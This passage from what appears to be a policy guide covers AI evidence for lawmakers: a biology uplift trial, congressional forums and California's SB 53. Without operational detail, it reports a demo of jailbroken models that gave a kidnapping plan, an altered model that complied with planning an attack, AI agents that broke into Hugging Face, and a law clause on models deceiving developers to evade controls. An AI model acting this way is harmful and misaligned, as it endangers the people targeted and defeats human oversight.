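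A lobbyist might summarize the trial as "The largest study of its kind proved that AI doesn't help amateurs make viruses. The people using it actually did worse." Nine successes are too few to prove that AI doesn't help. A campaigner might say "AI makes amateurs 1.4 times as likely to build a virus, and perhaps 2.6 times." This leaves out the lower end of the interval, where AI makes no difference or lowers their chances, and it applies an estimate for single tasks to the whole job. Participants were also given the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

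A briefing could fairly summarize the results this way: "In mid-2025, AI did not clearly help novices complete a demanding series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. It probably helped a little with individual steps. The trial was too small to rule out a larger benefit, and it did not test experts or newer models."

The trial gives policymakers good reason to stop treating high scores on biology questions as proof that amateurs have become dangerous. The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer, and that some even outperformed experts. The two findings can both be true because laboratory work also takes practical skill. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The trial doesn't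 justify dropping safeguards, however. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, and it didn't test how well filters work, since they were off for everyone with AI.

### Showing instead of telling

A live demonstration, unlike a chart, lets legislators question a model themselves and see how it answers. On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed session, open to all House members, with AI models without safeguards. Researchers and students from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, ran the session, and members entered some of the requests themselves (NCITE, 2026). Politico's report, which the committee reprinted as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), quotes the chairman, Andrew Garbarino, who asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three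 seconds. In NCITE's own research, a model with its safeguards intact refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while an altered model complied.

One example is enough to prove that something is possible. The session showed that some models will answer requests that mainstream products refuse. Members could ask their own questions, so it was hard to claim that the researchers had rehearsed every answer.

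The demonstration could not show how often such models give dangerous answers. If the audience sees only the success, a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts looks the same as one that always does. A fast answer also may not be correct, or better than what a search engine would find. Hong and colleagues included an internet-only group to make this comparison, but a demonstration normally has no such group.

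Presenters could easily fix part of this by writing a long list of requests in advance and letting members draw ten at random. If the model complied with all ten, the audience could be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with at least about 74 per cent of the list, because a model with a lower rate would comply with all ten less than one time in 20.

A demonstration doesn't settle what the policy should be. Requiring companies to test new models before release would not affect altered models that people can already get. In May, Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos's hacking skills to the same committee, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). An aide who attended told CyberScoop that it "reinforced the urgency" of getting the best American models to federal cyber defenders. That may well be right, but it also suited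 the company giving the demonstration.

### Words and numbers for uncertainty

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, later told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

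American intelligence agencies now attach percentages to words of probability, and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses "likely" for 66 per cent or more. A legislator who deals with both subjects could be confused, so a briefer on AI should give the number as well as the word. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers interpreted such words in sentences from the climate panel's reports. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the scientists intended, even when they had the official definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem.

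Those readers were volunteers, but in 2017 Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser published survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received probabilities as numbers rather than words were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. This counts against the common worry that numbers make decision-makers overconfident. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers did make overconfidence worse. The decisions were hypothetical and concerned national security, so the findings may not carry over fully to a congressional aide judging an AI bill.

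Many researchers fear that admitting uncertainty will make officials trust them less. In experiments with members of the public, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more.

The intelligence agencies' rules also tell analysts to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the estimate. AI risk estimates badly need this separation. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 forecasters' and biology experts' estimates of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range. An official who hears only the median will think the experts know far more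 than they do.

### How much evidence should come first

Hardly anyone opposes evidence-based AI policy in principle. The disagreement is about whether lawmakers should wait for direct evidence of harm.

People who want to wait before regulating can cite the biology trial. The same forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure, and the virologists among them were the least accurate. A law based on their forecasts would have assumed a benefit that did not appear in the trial. Regulation also has drawbacks even when it works as intended. Filters meant to stop weapons research sometimes block ordinary scientific questions, and a statute built around a poor measure can stay in force for many years after the measure falls out of use.

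*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. It notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own systems, as Anthropic's cuts to the METR report show. The paper calls for the first rules to make companies and governments look for risks.

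Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view of what should count as evidence. They argue that medicine can insist on randomised trials because its science is mature, while the science of testing AI is not. They would therefore let lawmakers use observed harm as well as predictions, simulations and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a system fail. This is reasonable, but it makes the adviser's job harder because predictions are easier than trial results to skew towards a favoured conclusion.

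The best argument against waiting for trial results is probably that trials take too long. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the biology trial writes that it took four people more than a year, during which companies launched four new frontier models. Legislators who insisted on such a trial before every decision would always be regulating an earlier generation of AI. The researcher suggests running trials about twice a year, with faster tests of each model in between, and wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

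That plan only works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. It fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, so the case for demanding evidence before release is strongest for those models. A measure that places little burden on companies, such as incident reporting, needs less proof than an order to stop a release. Similarly, emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act can last longer after a final finding than after a preliminary one.

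Before the next trial, an adviser can also ask officials which result would change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters this. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if a repeat trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. A congressional committee could ask its members a similar question about safeguards and record their answers before anyone knows the result. The original trial cost $1.9 million, which a federal agency could easily afford, though the researcher says that people able to run one are harder to find than the money.

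## Forums, roundtables and conferences

A convening is an organised meeting of several groups, here technical researchers, governance experts and officials. It lets lawmakers hear experts argue with one another, whereas an official usually hears only one side in a private visit. Congress has held many convenings on AI since 2023, and other governments have held bigger ones. Whether anyone has to turn the discussion into a text afterwards probably matters more than the guest list, which tends to get most of the attention.

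### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, formed a working group on AI with three other senators, two of them Republicans. AI falls under many committees, and the group wanted senators to learn about it together while those committees did their usual work. The group started with three briefings that summer. The third, on 11 July, was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. The briefers included the director of national intelligence and the deputy defence secretary, according to The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*.

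Senators drew different lessons from the same briefing. Chris Coons, a Democrat, left more convinced that the Senate had to legislate but saw no agreement between the parties on how. Marco Rubio, a Republican, doubted that American rules could contain a technology that other countries would develop anyway. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, said in Fox News' *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of ‘existential’ threat* (2023) that he was no more worried than before but knew more about what American and Chinese systems could do. Schumer said legislation would take months rather than years.

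Nine AI Insight Forums followed in the autumn. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology executives attended the first, on 13 September. AP's *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence* reported that they met in private to discuss how to pass a bipartisan law within a year.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the group designed its nine forums. Senators acted as moderators, and the group invited all their colleagues and relevant staff. It wanted experts to challenge each other candidly, so it aimed to bring AI developers and their suppliers together with academics, unions and civil rights groups at each forum. More than 150 experts took part, or about 17 per forum. If 17 people each speak for five minutes, the opening remarks take almost an hour and a half before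 any debate can begin. Only one forum was mainly about safeguarding against AI risks, while others covered subjects such as jobs, elections and copyright.

The group published its conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap". Its best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. That figure came from a national commission that finished its work in 2021, so the senators could have adopted it without holding any forums. In Kingdon's terms, they took a proposal that was already in the policy stream.

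The roadmap was much vaguer about rules. It supported funding for the new US AI Safety Institute and for government work on testing AI systems. But it mostly encouraged committees to "consider" or "explore" new legal duties, which they could do without writing a bill. For example, it recommended exploring whether and when the law should require AI systems to be explainable.

Three years after the forums, Congress had passed none of the broad AI rules that senators had discussed, and senators still hadn't settled who was responsible for AI. In November 2026, John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, complained that too little had happened since the working group formed. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, according to WFTV. He wanted a select committee to handle AI in one place. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, liked the idea. Ted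 Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

### Did the closed doors matter?

In June 2023, before the forums began, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected to the private meetings. They renewed the complaint in November 2026 in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). They argue that executives got extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could not check what they said. They also think the secrecy helped to kill the legislation, because voters never learned what the proposals were or why they were needed.

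The only public record of the forums is the roadmap's appendix, which lists those who attended and links to their written statements. Outsiders can therefore read what the experts planned to say but not how they answered each other, and those exchanges were supposedly the reason for holding forums instead of collecting papers.

The claim that secrecy helped to defeat the bills is harder to accept. Congress was also holding public hearings on AI at the time, and Hickok had testified at one in March 2023. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. In September 2026 the public knew far more about AI risk, and Congress still passed nothing. Publicity may be necessary for a law of this kind, but it isn't enough. A simpler explanation for the forums' poor results is that they ended with advice to committees that had no obligation to take it.

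A weakness of hearings is that some of the most important people may not come. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a public hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Altman does not refuse all hearings, and he testified publicly to the Senate in May 2023. But at this one he would have faced questions about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a day after a campaign group sued the company over the break-in.

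The hearing put useful evidence on the record. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents now act so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use other AI systems to watch them. He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Several senators supported him, while Hawley preferred to make developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the session closed without agreement on next steps, so the public hearing had the same trouble producing a text as the private forums.

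### Companies and committees in the House

On 18 March 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met privately with members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee. Nine days earlier Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Thomas (2026), in *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit*, relays a report that the dispute came up only briefly and that members focused on security, including how outsiders can copy advanced AI systems. Members would probably have spent much more time on the lawsuit if the meeting had been held in front of cameras instead of in private.

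On 23 April OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff two separate classified briefings on their new models' hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that they also discussed a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". Few nonprofits could get as much access as OpenAI, which said it had briefed several committees in both chambers that week, as well as the White House.

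Staff need these briefings because, until a model is released, its developer may be the only organisation that knows much about it. But the two companies briefed staff separately, so neither had to respond to the other. Both were also working to give federal agencies access to their models, so they had an interest in making the models sound useful as well as dangerous. A committee could reduce this problem with little effort by sending both companies the same written questions and showing the answers to an independent tester with a security clearance.

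The day before those briefings, the same committee held its closed demonstration of models without safeguards. August Pfluger, a Republican, told reporters afterwards that the demonstration was "very scary" and that AI needed guardrails. His colleague Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind". The organisers of a private session can leave attendees free to discuss it publicly afterwards, as these members did. Aides who attend a classified briefing have much less freedom to do so.

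A week earlier, on 16 April, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee had tried a looser format, inviting company executives, academics and policy experts to a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, members asked about chatbots handling government data, fake pornographic images, military AI that might refuse to kill, the war with Iran, energy use, and how a congressional district could attract AI companies. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction".

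Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He then said that the federal government should seriously fund AI safety research, because people need to know a lot more about how the models work. This was the most promising moment in the reported discussion, because a worried member and a sceptical expert had found something they might both support. A chairman who wanted a result could have stopped there and asked whether everyone else agreed.

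The roundtable also weakens the usual argument that politicians speak honestly only in private. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said in remarks that reached the press that he had no faith in Congress to adopt sensible rules. He probably would not have been much franker in private. Companies discussing an unfixed security flaw have a stronger case for secrecy than lawmakers discussing their fears.

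### Sanders in public and in private

Bernie Sanders organised two events on the same subject in 2026, which makes them useful to compare. The first, a panel of about 75 minutes, was livestreamed from the Capitol on 29 April. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, spoke alongside two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined by video.

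Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four panellists thought prominent warnings about extinction were not overstated. Viewers therefore heard the reasons for worry but no challenge to them from someone like Atkinson. Sanders also said there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. That is unfair, because one of the 2023 forums was about this kind of danger, but it is understandable given how little came of that forum.

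The panel's main advantage was that it included Chinese experts. Xue called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative" and said the two countries had a shared interest in safety research. American lawmakers constantly hear that regulation would help China win, but few hear a Chinese reply. However, Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, so his view is some evidence of how Chinese officials want to present their policy and weaker evidence of what Chinese companies will do. A livestream at least lets other China specialists hear him and respond.

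The second event was a private briefing on 16 September, in the week when alarm in Congress was at its height. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Sanders wrote to every senator promising a discussion of the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The speakers, who had one hour, were Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face for METR. Stan (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. This protected the meeting from company spin, but it also meant that nobody could speak for OpenAI when the discussion turned to its agents.

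Sanders had invited both parties, but according to HuffPost Greece (2026), which cites NBC News, John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who came. At least five Republican senators had spoken to reporters after the classified briefing of July 2023, which a bipartisan group had called for. The most obvious difference is the host, since Sanders had already introduced legislation to pause AI development and a Republican could reasonably expect an hour of arguments for it. The timing may have mattered too, because the November election was close.

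A few hours after the briefing, Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked Kennedy's kill-switch bill with a single objection. Paul said that acting before anyone understood the technology could kill innovation. If Kennedy was the only Republican senator at the briefing, Paul had not heard it. Because one objection can stop a bill, organisers should put more effort into persuading likely objectors to attend than into recruiting another Nobel laureate.

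Kennedy's own position had changed. After the 2023 briefing he joked that AI could make our lives better "if it doesn't kill us first". In 2026 he had a bill, and he described the danger as AI ceasing to be a tool and becoming an independent species. So much happened in the meantime that neither briefing can account for much of the change.

As with other private briefings, the public knows only what participants chose to repeat. Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, a remark that NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) and many other outlets carried. His reason was that many researchers now expect AI to surpass humans within a few years. Experts disagree a great deal about that forecast, and a critic at a hearing could have asked him how he got from "a few years" to "a year". Cotra could have given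 senators the most detailed evidence, since she had worked on the investigation itself, but far fewer reports quoted her.

The organisers were pleased with the result. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports that Sanders saw growing urgency among members of Congress. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, Cirrone (2026) reports that Tegmark thought concern was finally breaking through in Washington. They may be right, but Coxon's resignation had already caused alarm a week earlier, and as host and speaker they are poorly placed to judge their own event.

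Tegmark's institute had held a conference in Washington the day before the briefing, where Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, spoke one after the other. Both warned about AI and attacked the technology billionaires, but their policies on China were nearly opposite. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital. The conference showed that fear of AI crosses party lines, which can help in the politics stream, but the disagreement over China would have stalled any attempt by the two men to write a bill together.

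### Meetings for working staff

Aides do most of the detailed work on a bill, and they won't learn how to define a frontier model from an hour with Hinton. Many have little direct experience of the systems they help to regulate. The Senate's sergeant at arms, who is in charge of its cybersecurity, has approved three chat programs for staff but no agents, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). An aide can therefore work on rules for agents without having used one in the office.

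There is a real security reason for this, because an agent with access to an office's files could leak them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a policy group for the technology industry, thinks security is often a pretext for moving slowly and points out that large companies manage the same risk. He has an interest in the government using more of the industry's products. The organiser of a training event can avoid this dispute by bringing its own laptops and letting aides try an agent on invented documents.

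Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has held a boot camp for congressional staff since 2022, and Transformer describes it as an annual event. It brings a small group of aides from both parties and both chambers to the campus for about three days of teaching. If teaching ran seven hours a day, an aide would get around 20 hours of instruction, compared with the one hour that senators had in September. Few offices can spare someone for that long, so the boot camp reaches only a small share of the people who work on AI bills.

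Another programme, the AI Policy Leadership Network, offers more senior policymakers dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These visits are a good way to meet engineers instead of lobbyists, but they also let the companies choose what visitors see, so a sensible trip would include some of the companies' critics there.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, held its first Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference in Washington over two days, starting on 31 May 2025, with partners including RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation. Engineers and policy specialists discussed tools that could make a policy work, such as ways to check where exported chips are, rather than teaching officials the basics.

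This kind of meeting suits questions with a technical answer. If Congress wants to require exported AI chips to report their location, for example, the drafters need to know how precise the reports would be, whether a smuggler could fake them, and what the feature would cost. Members of both chambers had introduced a chip location bill earlier that May, so the conference can't have given them the idea, but engineers could still tell the drafters which version would fail. Engineers have no special authority to decide whether the United States should restrict chip sales at all, which is a political question.

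The results of training are difficult to trace, because an aide who learns how developers test a model may use that knowledge in several bills without mentioning where it came from. Organisers could still test what aides learned instead of asking whether they enjoyed the course. For example, they could give each aide a flawed draft clause before the course and a similar one six months later, and count how many of the mistakes the aide finds each time.

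### Bletchley and the Security Council

The British government held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its officials negotiated a declaration with other governments before the summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed it. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, leading AI companies and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, supported government testing of new models before release.

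A text that so many governments can sign will impose few obligations. The Bletchley declaration created no legal duties, and the companies' promise to allow testing was voluntary. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Later that year the British and American institutes did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in advance. The summit therefore led to some of the promised testing, though any company could have refused without breaking the law.

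Bletchley still had more lasting results than most of the meetings in Congress. The governments agreed on follow-up work, including an international scientific report and further summits, and someone was responsible for each part. The British institute had staff and a budget, so it could continue its work after the summit. The guest list drew the same complaint as the Insight Forums. More than 100 unions, campaigners and academics signed a letter beforehand that called the summit a closed-door event dominated by big technology companies.

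Xue told Sanders's panel that the summits and the United Nations' work on AI remain "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He blamed uncertainty about the risks and tension between Washington and Beijing. For example, Clark and Zeng both briefed the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, which ended without a resolution. The Council's 15 members can impose obligations on every country, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

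On 23 September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the Council on the risks of AI. A warning from the people building the technology probably carries more weight with ambassadors than the same warning from a campaigner. But a briefing doesn't commit a government to anything, and Council members mostly read prepared statements instead of cross-examining their guests. One week later Altman stayed away from Hawley's hearing, where a senator could have pressed him for answers.

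### Designing a convening around a decision

Many organisers of private meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This protects an official who wants to ask a basic question, but it gives too much protection to a company making a factual claim about its product, because nobody can later hold the company to it. It would be better to keep the discussion private, which preserves much of the candour, but publish the guest list, the funders and any factual claims that a company wants lawmakers to rely on.

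The guest list should depend on the meeting's purpose. To get a subject onto the Senate's agenda, Hinton is an excellent choice, because busy people will come to hear him. If a committee already has a bill, it needs the aides who will edit it, the lawyers who draft legislation, and engineers who know whether a test is possible. Inviting every affected group makes a meeting fairer, but it is almost impossible to agree on legal wording with 17 experts who came to talk about different things.

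Suppose the House Energy and Commerce Committee is deciding whether outside assessors should see a developer's unredacted records. A Republican and a Democratic aide could jointly invite 12 people, including two company engineers, two independent testers and a critic of the proposal. Five-minute introductions would take an hour, and the group could spend two more hours editing a draft clause on a screen. They could end by recording which words they agreed on, which they didn't, and who would redraft the disputed words by what date. The meeting would get less press coverage than the events Sanders organised, but it would give the committee text to vote on.

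| Convening | Who invited whom | Access and length | Text expected? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate briefings and Insight Forums, 2023 | Four senators from both parties invited all senators and more than 150 experts | Private; three briefings and nine forums | Yes, a roadmap | The May 2024 roadmap, but no broad AI law |
| House Oversight roundtable, 16 April 2026 | A subcommittee invited executives, academics and policy experts | One session, which the press reported | No | Wide discussion, with no agreed proposal reported |
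| OpenAI and Anthropic briefings, 23 April 2026 | Each company met House Homeland Security staff separately | Classified | No | No public result |
| Sanders's panel, 29 April 2026 | Sanders invited two researchers based in North America and two in China | Livestreamed; about 75 minutes | No | A public record of Chinese experts' views |
| Sanders's briefing, 16 September 2026 | Sanders invited all senators to hear Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra; one Republican senator came | Private; one hour | No | Paul blocked Kennedy's bill hours later |
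| Hawley's hearing, 30 September 2026 | A Senate subcommittee invited witnesses; Altman declined | Public | No | Evidence on the record, but no agreement on next steps |
| Stanford HAI boot camp, annual | Stanford invites aides from both parties | Participants only; about three days | No | Better-trained staff, with an effect on laws that is hard to trace |
| FAR.AI conference, 2025 | FAR.AI and its partners invited engineers and policy specialists | Two days | No | Technical advice on policies such as chip location checks |
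| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | The UK invited governments, companies and researchers | Mostly private; two days | Yes, negotiated in advance | A declaration, a scientific report, further summits and voluntary testing |
| UN Security Council briefing, 23 September 2026 | The Council heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | Formal Council meetings are usually public | No | Too recent to judge |

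## From expert advice to legal text

The Senate's AI forums produced advice that no committee had to act on. California, by contrast, turned an expert report on frontier models into a statute in under four months in 2025. The legislature published its drafts and staff analyses throughout, so we can trace each recommendation into the law or to the point where it was dropped.

### The veto and the working group

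In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, its developer could have been penalised up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

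Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law limited to the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, so Wiener had a rough idea of what kind of bill Newsom might sign.

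Newsom asked three people to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments, and finished in June. It took no position on any bill.

Wiener already had a bill, SB 53, which had started the year as a modest proposal to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July, when the bill was halfway through the legislature, he added safety duties drawn from the report. The California Legislature's *SB 53* credits the working group in its opening findings with recommending "sound principles".

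### Matching the report to the law

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, explains how Wiener and the committee added the group's advice to the bill. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, lists what they later removed. The table compares both analyses with the group's report.

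| What the working group advised | What SB 53 requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety and security practices | Large developers publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it | Any standard that the framework has to meet |
| Disclose testing before release, including how independent outside testers were | Summaries of the tests, their results and the part outsiders played | Details of the testers' access, and of what the company stopped them from saying |
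| Have third parties assess the risks | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Yearly audits, which the July version would have required from 2030 |
| Protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits when they test models | Nothing | The whole recommendation |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protection for staff who manage serious risks | Contractors, whom the July version covered |
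| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from others | Developers report within 15 days, and the public may report too | Most incidents that injure nobody |
| Oversee models that companies use internally | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | Publication, which the July version required |
| Concentrate on risks beyond those of earlier technology | An exemption for harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere | Nothing |
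| Let officials update the thresholds, or replace them | The Department of Technology sends the legislature advice every year | The attorney general's power to change the definition by regulation |
| Disclose training data and how people use the models | Nothing | The whole recommendation, though an earlier California law covers some training data |

The missing protection for researchers has received less attention than the missing audits. Bommasani and colleagues explain that many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access to the model. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a legal safe harbour. This protection would have placed very little burden on the companies and helped the independent testers whose evidence legislators say they want.

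When the working group asked for reactions to its March draft, people responded that AI auditing was a young field with few agreed standards, and the group recorded this in its final report. In July the committee cited the comment and delayed the audit clause until 2030 to give the industry time to find enough auditors. Wiener dropped the audits in September, although the delay had already addressed the objection.

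Without audits, the law depends heavily on companies' own promises. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its framework, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the law's $500 million threshold. It could also reduce that risk by promising less, but it would have to publish the weaker framework and its reasons within 30 days, and reporters and rivals would notice.

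### A few words about incidents

The July version of SB 53 required a developer to report any loss of control that caused "death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property". The final version covers only death and bodily injury. The July version also required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Under the final version, a developer doesn't have to report a theft until it has led to death or bodily injury.

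The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this wording. If it hurt nobody, the clause on loss of control doesn't apply. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for months over whether that clause applies. The July wording would have been much easier to apply, because investigating and repairing a break-in costs money.

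OpenAI now supports closing part of this gap. Lehane writes that it has asked California to require companies to notify any organisation whose security their models breach during development or testing.

The narrower definition still partly follows the experts' advice. Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because agencies that ask for too much can miss the serious reports among the trivial ones. They also wanted regular reviews, so that officials could widen the definition as they learned. The law requires the state's emergency office to publish yearly totals, according to Mayer Brown (2025), but the first are not due until January 2027, and the totals won't include the kinds of incident that nobody has to report.

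One change made the law broader. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowers the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to 50.

Most of the cuts appeared in print on 5 September. The committee met on 11 September, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An adviser who had studied the July text over the summer therefore had eight days to read the new version, find the problems and reach a senator.

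Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### What other states took and added

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed its own frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, which gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California's committee noticed the difference in July and added a 24-hour deadline for developers to warn the authorities about an imminent danger to life.

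California's SB 53 in turn influenced New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law. The changes cut the maximum penalties the legislature had approved from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

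Illinois legislators included in SB 315 the audits that California had dropped. California returned to auditing with two bills. SB 813 would let the state designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. Both address the shortage of trustworthy auditors that people had complained about in 2025. According to Lehane, both had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were on their way to Newsom. OpenAI endorsed them that day, along with two other California bills, and said it had previously declined to endorse some of the four.

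A clause that legislators cut from one bill can soon become law elsewhere, so the adviser who wrote it should keep the text and the evidence behind it.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The act leaves most of the details to a code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

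The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. About 1,000 people took part, too many to negotiate the wording together, so the chairs wrote the text and everyone else commented on it. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code of practice on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

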